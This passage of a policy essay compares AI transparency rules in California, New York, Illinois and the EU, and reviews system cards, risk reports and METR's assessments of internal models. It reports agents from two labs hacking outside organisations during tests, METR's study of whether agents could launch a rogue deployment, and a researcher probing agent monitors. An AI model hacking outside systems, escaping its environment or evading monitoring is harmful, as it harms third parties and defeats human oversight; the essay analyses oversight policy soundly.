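The report on a qualifying incident can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies legislators and the governor see may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets.

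From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The report's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link, so the public will presumably be able to read the report. Readers may learn how many incidents there were and roughly what kind, up to a year late. The report need not cover the Hugging Face attack or the internal-use summaries.

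### Employees and penalties

The state could also learn about a hidden model from someone who works on it. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

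Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The public will see only an anonymised annual report from the attorney general, also starting in January 2027.

The protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the model may not qualify, and the legislature removed contractors before passing the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An older state law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, but an engineer may see something dangerous that is legal. The Act doesn't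 protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not help any employees among the two dozen or more people who told Mills about the debates over unreleased models.

A large developer that breaks the reporting rules or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. Bad publicity probably deters them more, but only if somebody outside learns of the violation, which is unlikely when it involves a summary that only a few officials may read.

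### What California has received so far

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal that Cal OES has built for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The office does not seem to have published how many of either it has received. A company on the default schedule would have sent about three summaries by early December 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether every large developer has sent theirs, or whether the office has acted on any.

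At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't address whether companies are complying.

The office is at least gaining expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved there from Oxford. An emergency agency needs people like him because it is hard to judge a summary of a model's risks without knowing what a good assessment looks like.

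### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. Both use its $500 million revenue threshold and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, its definition of a critical safety incident, so neither would require a report of the theft imagined above. The table shows the main differences. The New York dates and deadline come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the New York penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Most of the Illinois details come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but the Illinois deadline comes from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

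| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |

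New York will create an office for this work in its Department of Financial Services. Fees from developers will fund the office, which can write rules and must publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Developers there must report whenever they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they have less excuse to wait for an investigation to finish.

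The power to write rules may be more useful than the shorter deadline. Nobody knows which facts about internal models will matter most in two years, and an office with that power may be able to ask for new facts without waiting for another statute. California considered letting its attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but chose annual recommendations from the Department of Technology instead.

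Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and must give the state the full report on request (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). California had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53.

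An auditor could check whether the company assessed its internal models as it promised, which an official with only a two-page summary cannot do. The public would learn the general conclusion, though months after the events. California may follow. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended mandatory outside checks and wider incident reporting. By then even OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, wanted a stronger law, according to Fortune (2026).

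### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came a few weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treats the model as the company's first launch with "High" cybersecurity ability, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, the company had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

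OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

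Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

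OpenAI's critics have a good point about the timing. A company that explains an ambiguous promise only in the system card for the model in question is interpreting its own rule just when the rule becomes hard to follow. The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. Still, the dispute had legal stakes, because the state could now enforce what had been a voluntary commitment.

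The Midas Project could make its complaint only because it had two public documents to compare. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own engineers, it would not have published a transparency report. Any gap between the framework and the company's conduct might have appeared in a confidential summary, if the company had noticed it and chosen to mention it.

### A reason to delay release

*Beware delaying public deployment* raises an objection to laws like SB 53. If a company has to publish its risk assessment when it releases a model, it can avoid publishing by keeping the model to itself. A law meant to inform the public might then leave the public without either the model or the information for longer.

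There is little sign that SB 53 has had this effect. A company can publish the report on the day of release, and no official has to approve it. The major developers were already publishing system cards, so the law adds little work. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which the duty delayed a release, and the other reasons for withholding a model, such as secrecy, cost and fear of misuse, are much stronger. The objection would be stronger if legislators required an expensive audit or a waiting period for each release.

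However, the timing of the duty causes a problem even when it doesn't affect a company's decision. While its pause lasts, Anthropic won't have to publish a transparency report for any model that it neither releases nor lets partners use. Anthropic may have excellent reasons to pause, but the public learns less about its models while they are unavailable.

Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on deployment and more on models that are not public. They favour periodic reports, citing the argument of METR and others that these save work and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. With a fixed schedule, a company cannot delay its report by postponing release.

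California's internal-use summary already follows such a schedule, but the public never sees it. The state could require a redacted public version and keep the sensitive details for officials, much as Charnock and colleagues propose for internal deployments. The public version could give less away to rivals by describing what a model can do and what the company lets it do, but not how the company built it.

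## Reports to a regulator under the European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union asks AI companies for test results, samples of what the model did in each test, and a written defence of the decision to go ahead. Companies send these reports to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that can demand further documents. In California, officials receive the same companies' own summaries of their risk assessments and have to take most of the content on trust. The EU system is probably the strongest now in operation for testing whether confidential reports can replace public release. But the fullest report isn't due until the model goes on sale, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover a model that is never sold.

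### How the Act and the Code fit together

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

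CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties the Act places on developers of models with systemic risk: they must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties only briefly. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to carry them out. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

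Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A company that signs and follows the Code can use this to show that it complies with the Act, while any other company must show compliance in some other way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the official text of the safety chapter, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

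*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. If these companies offer advanced models in the EU, they still have duties under the Act, but they have not promised the AI Office the reports that the Code describes.

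### What the AI Office receives

A company must first notify the Commission that it has, or will have, a model above the computing threshold. Article 52 of the Act sets a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice may arrive before training ends. Officials learn from it that a large model exists or soon will, but they learn little about what the model can do.

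The safety chapter (also available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) also requires the company to have a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests its models, including those it only uses internally, and how it decides which risks are acceptable. The company sorts risks into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its existing models have reached. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

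The Model Report is much more detailed. It describes the model's design, training and abilities, and how the company has used it and expects to use it, including any work on other models. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must supply all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. These examples give officials some chance of noticing the kind of cheating that Britain's AI Security Institute found. Rare behaviour could easily not appear in five examples, but the AI Office can ask for more.

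The report must also outline how the company will develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones.

The company must submit its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The company must later update the report if something undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident or a large gain in ability. For its most capable public models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

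The AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports unless a national security law requires redactions. This exception could matter for American companies, because the US government's benchmark for hacking abilities is classified.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model before release as well. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most tests, and evaluators should get a version with few or no safeguards where one exists. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

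The public gets much less information than the regulator. A company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report, without sensitive details, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chapter sets no deadline for publishing them.

### Deadlines for incidents

A signatory must report a serious incident even if the model involved is not yet on sale. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

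| Kind of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of the resolution.

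Unlike California's SB 53, these rules would make a company report the theft of its best model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.

### A model released after three months, and one never released

Suppose a signatory that already sells AI models starts using a new one internally on 1 March and releases it on 1 June. By 1 March the AI Office should know from the notification that the model exists, and from the framework how the company plans to assess it. An earlier report on another model may have included a rough description of the new one.

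From March to May, the company must keep assessing the model with fairly light tests, but it doesn't have to send anyone the results. The AI Office may hear nothing more unless it asks questions or something goes seriously wrong. It receives the full test results on 1 June or, with the extension, about three weeks later. By then the public can use the model and has probably seen a system card. The AI Office would therefore learn the details of the model's capabilities three months after the company's employees did, and no earlier than the company's customers.

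If the company never releases the model, it does not have to submit a Model Report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a legal analysis from January 2026, concludes that European regulators may see a company's policies and its eventual accidents, but not the abilities of its internal models. If the company uses the hidden model to develop a public one, the public model's report should mention this in general terms, but it would not have to include the hidden model's test results. Officials in California might learn more about such a model from their brief quarterly summaries than the AI Office learns from the Code.

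A model in constant internal use may also change from week to week. Under the Code, the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that many small changes could add up to a much more capable model even if none of them passes the company's threshold.

### Whether the Act reaches internal use

Once a company places a model on the market, its duties cover the model's whole life, including the months before release. The AI Act's requirements for a model that stays inside the company are less clear, because the Act never expressly mentions internal deployment.

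The answer depends partly on the distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a usable tool built around a model, such as a coding assistant that can open files and run programs. The Act applies to a system when its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes a developer's "own use in the Union". A coding assistant for a company's own engineers in Dublin would probably count. For a general-purpose model, however, the Act mentions only placing on the market, which means first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity".

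*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that placing a model on the market could include using it in the developer's own business. It cites Commission guidelines that list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* adds that a company which uses a model internally nearly always builds it into a system first. On its reading of Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, the model then counts as being on the market.

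But the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* also supports the opposing view, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. It also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

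The Act contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that comes before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reconciles them by applying Article 2(8) only until internal deployment begins. On this reading, an internally deployed model is exempt only if scientific research is its sole purpose, so the Act would cover one that also helps the company's lawyers and personnel staff.

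I find this reading persuasive for a model with many uses across a company. It is weaker for a model that only researchers in California use, to build its successor, which is the kind of internal model that worries people most. The company could claim that the model exists only for research and that nobody uses it in the EU. Regulators could reply that improving a commercial product is not purely scientific research, but scholars quoted in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* doubt that the exemptions clearly exclude commercial work. A company might then avoid the Act by organising its work as research.

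### The Commission's first questions

For the first year, the AI Office could do little if a company ignored its duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. A company with sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

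The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, on how companies must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help. A panel of scientists advises the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model by a simple majority vote. An alert lets the Office demand documents or begin an evaluation, according to the Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

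These powers could make up for much of what the reports leave out, but officials need to know that an internal model is worth asking about, and they need enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, an article by Pisonero Hernández, gives a headline figure of 40 people working on AI safety.

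The Commission used its new powers within about two months. In October, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Euronews linked the enquiries to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

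On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during testing and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That only slightly strengthens the Commission's case, because the companies had meant to keep their tests inside closed environments.

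The Commission's argument is stronger if the companies later placed the models involved on the market, because their duties would then also cover the earlier tests. It can also point out that both companies signed the Code, which calls for isolating models and reporting cyberattacks at every stage of development. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. Even if the Commission won, companies might not have to file Model Reports on models they never release, because the Code ties those reports to release.

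### What people outside the AI Office can learn

Confidential reports can make a company more careful, because a developer that has to justify its decisions to officials who can check the evidence has a reason to test its models properly. The officials can also order changes if they find a serious fault. Customers benefit even if they never see the reports. But as with government testing, banks and hospitals can prepare only if somebody passes on a warning.

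The Code provides for companies to advise officials mainly after something has gone wrong. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where the rules require it, to national authorities, and the company must include any recommendations for what officials should do. The Model Report has no equivalent section, so a company could report that its newest model makes an attack on hospitals much easier without having to suggest how hospitals should respond.

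The AI Office would have to turn the reports it reads into useful warnings. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI and working out what it meant for the Office, and they wanted a dedicated foresight unit. There has been some progress since. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October on models escaping control and on AI that improves itself. The panel's members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

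The forecasts in the companies' safety frameworks may be the most useful material for a public warning. If several companies expected their models to reach a new level of hacking ability within six months, the AI Office could publish a combined estimate without naming any of them or revealing how their models work. This would give defenders a longer "adaptation buffer," as Toner calls it. A power company could begin hiring security staff and replacing old equipment without knowing which models prompted the warning.

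## The view that the public should be told what unreleased models can do

Some people want AI companies to tell the public what their unreleased models can do, soon after the companies find out themselves. A bank, for example, can't prepare for a hacking ability that only a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento has read about. A published account can reach people whom officials wouldn't have thought to warn, without letting anyone use the model. But the account has to contain the right facts, and since readers can't check it by trying the model, they need some other reason to believe it.

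### Announcing an ability when it appears

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of California's SB 53. A few weeks after the veto, their TIME article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) set out four measures they could both support.

Under the first measure, a company would inform the public when it first observes that a model has a "novel and major capability", as its own safety plan defines one. It would announce only that the capability exists and could keep the method secret. The government's AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, could make the announcement without naming the company.

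Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Companies would also publish their safety cases, or arguments that their models won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts redacted. No official would have to approve a safety case, since the purpose was to let outside scientists look for mistakes. The fourth measure was legal protection for whistleblowers.

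Their reasons were largely political. A public that doesn't know what companies are building may pass bad laws, or none when it needs some. They also thought a company could conceivably build a world-changing system that only its staff and perhaps a few senior officials knew about. They considered such an imbalance of power inconsistent with republican government. Confidential reports to a regulator would not remove this objection, because they would add only a few officials to those who know.

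California's SB 53 contains weaker versions of the last two measures. Neither the American state laws nor the EU's Code of Practice includes the first, which would require a company to make a public announcement when a model has certain capabilities, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Under such a rule, if they had recognised its hacking ability within two weeks and announced it at once, the public would have heard by 10 March, four weeks earlier than it did.

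The rule would still depend on the company, because its safety plan determines which abilities count and its testers have to notice them. A vague plan would produce few announcements. Companies have been slow to publish test results even for models already on sale. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the policy institute IAPS, told Transformer that companies should disclose abilities sooner after noticing them, to give the public more time to prepare.

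### Choosing what to publish

By 2026 proposals had become more specific. Charnock and colleagues sort the information that companies should disclose about internal models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They intend the list for both public documents and private reports to regulators. The benefits and risks of publication differ between the categories.

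| Information about internal models | Main benefit of publishing it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the models can do | Defenders learn what attackers may soon be able to do | Rivals learn what is achievable, and detailed results may help attackers |
| Usage: what work the models do, and how independently | Readers can judge how far AI is automating AI research | Rivals learn the company's research strategy and may automate faster |
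| Safety mitigations: how the company monitors and restrains the models | Outside experts can find weaknesses, and other companies can copy what works | An employee or a model may learn how to evade the monitoring |
| Governance: who decides, and under what rules | Readers can hold the company to its own procedures | A good procedure on paper may reassure people too much |

Different readers need different categories of information. A hospital mostly needs to know what a model can do, while a legislator who worries about AI building its own successors needs to know how the company uses it internally. Information about internal use is hard to get even after a public release, because a customer who uses a model every day can't see what the company's researchers do with it.

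Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their IAPS guide so that one kind of report on internal use could satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. A company would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would use it to argue that this use was safe. The report could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model.

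The guide suggests indicators to report for each combination of three risk factors and two sources of threat, one of which is people inside the company. Most of the indicators could appear in a public summary, but those on insider threats are meant mainly for regulators. This division is sensible because details of how an AI company restricts access to its model weights could greatly help a thief and are of no use to a bank.

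Some of the most useful facts to publish reveal very little sensitive information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists, among the information to share, the names of the teams and outside bodies that test a model, their resources, and how many weeks or months they have. A reader who learns that the testers had five days will trust a clean result less. The paper also examines promises 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about their safety work, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether the exception applies, so it can invoke it whenever it likes.

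Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. A developer could then give each group the detail it needs. For example, a software maintainer might get a technical account of an ability weeks before the public reads one paragraph about it.

### The system card for Mythos Preview

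Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too good at hacking to release broadly. System cards normally accompany products, but almost nobody who read this one could become a customer, so it served mainly as a warning and an explanation of the decision.

Published results for Mythos Preview stayed useful for months because people who had never used the model could later compare GLM-5.3 with it. Others can compare later models with a disclosed score as long as they can run the same test.

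A card gives the company's view of a model at one time, and 244 pages are a lot for a hospital's only computer technician to read. Unless somebody picks out the few pages that matter to hospitals and explains how to act on them, the public warning will hardly reach the people who need it.

### A risk report every few months

A company can instead report on all its models at regular intervals, whether or not it plans to release them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. One section dealt with the risk that AI would speed up the company's own research.

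According to the public version, AI had sped up this research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

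The wording mattered because Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have thought this much less likely, even though Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate.

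METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review of them. The risk report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability, a staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR noted that Anthropic summarised the results and that the reviewers did not assess whether it was right to leave out the rest.

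An outside review makes such a report more believable, but its terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, relying entirely on the internal version. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers of a favourable review written on these terms can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published. METR expected different terms for its later work.

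### A theorem as evidence

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős conjectured that as more points are placed on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The disproof means that some arrangements have more of these pairs than he thought possible.

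Publishing a proof has the great advantage that a mathematician can check it line by line without using the model or trusting OpenAI. Outsiders can't do this with a score on a secret benchmark or a statement that engineers have become four times as productive. A proof of a famous conjecture also needs little explanation to convince people that something has changed, at least if they know how long others have tried to find one.

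A correct proof is much less informative about the model as a whole. It doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much the attempt cost, and it couldn't have revealed the faults that people later found in the model. The company also chooses which results to announce, and a new theorem is better publicity than a new way to shut down a power station. If the public hears only about the successes that make good publicity, it will learn least about the abilities it most needs to prepare for.

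### Google DeepMind's index

A company can also publish how fast its models are improving. A capability index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The company plots each new model's number against the date, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress. If AI is speeding up AI research, the line should become steeper.

Google DeepMind has an internal index of this kind, which it discussed when it published Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate and the company saw no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

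A single score above the trend is hard to interpret. Suppose an index has been rising by 2 points a month and a new model scores 3 points more than expected. The company is a month and a half ahead of the trend. If the jump came from a one-time purchase of chips, later scores should stay slightly above the old trend and rise at the same rate. If AI has made the company's researchers faster, later scores should move further and further above the old trend. Outsiders can distinguish these cases only if the company keeps publishing the index.

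Six weeks later the company's emphasis had changed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) described a Financial Times interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in the pace of their release, with four variants between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process ran without people. The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because AI may have become much more useful in those weeks, or may have been helping the company keep to a trend that would otherwise have flattened. But the October report would have given readers a calmer picture than the interview did.

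METR's measurement at Anthropic shows how much such an index depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

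Anthropic may really be accelerating while Google DeepMind isn't, but some of the contrast may come from differences between their indexes. If every company used the same tests and reported on the same dates, the public could tell how much of the contrast is real. Shared tests and dates are much easier to arrange than access to the models.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious public account so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the AI agents the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, and published the report on 19 May.

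Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a confidential report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their private facts METR could disclose publicly.

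The evaluators gathered their own evidence in addition to what the companies told them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also collected incidents from published documents and private company reports. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents.

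METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it hard to shut down.

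None of this depended on a product launch. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the process to be repeatable at regular intervals. METR considers this approach much more promising for such risks than the usual practice of assessing one model at its release. It could also state a limit on the danger with fewer caveats than in earlier work, because it had seen the best models at all four companies and knew how the companies used them.

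The companies had no right to approve the public report. In some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluations for review and approval. This time it sent the companies a draft one week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made only minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. If one had withdrawn because it disliked its confidential report, the public might have read an assessment of three companies without knowing that a fourth had taken part.

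The companies could also redact or anonymise private information. METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR said nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

The last weakness was METR's need for good relations with the companies. It therefore set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader's comment below the summary points out that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide. Money is a smaller difficulty, since METR raised commitments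 of about $71 million in the six months to August. A law that required outside assessments would strengthen its position, and Illinois will begin requiring annual audits in 2028.

The report was a slow warning, published nine weeks after the assessment window closed and six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A nine-week delay may not matter much for a slow-moving problem such as poor monitoring, but it would use up much of the time defenders have if hacking ability jumped suddenly.

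METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies seems to have appeared by early December. In November it published a deeper study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. The study came out a week after the work ended, so a long delay isn't inevitable, but it provides little information about the other three companies.

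### Helping rivals

A company that announces a new ability gives its competitors a goal and shows them that it is achievable. Their investors may also ask why they don't have the same ability. If competitors respond by moving faster, a warning about dangerous AI could lead them to build more of it sooner.

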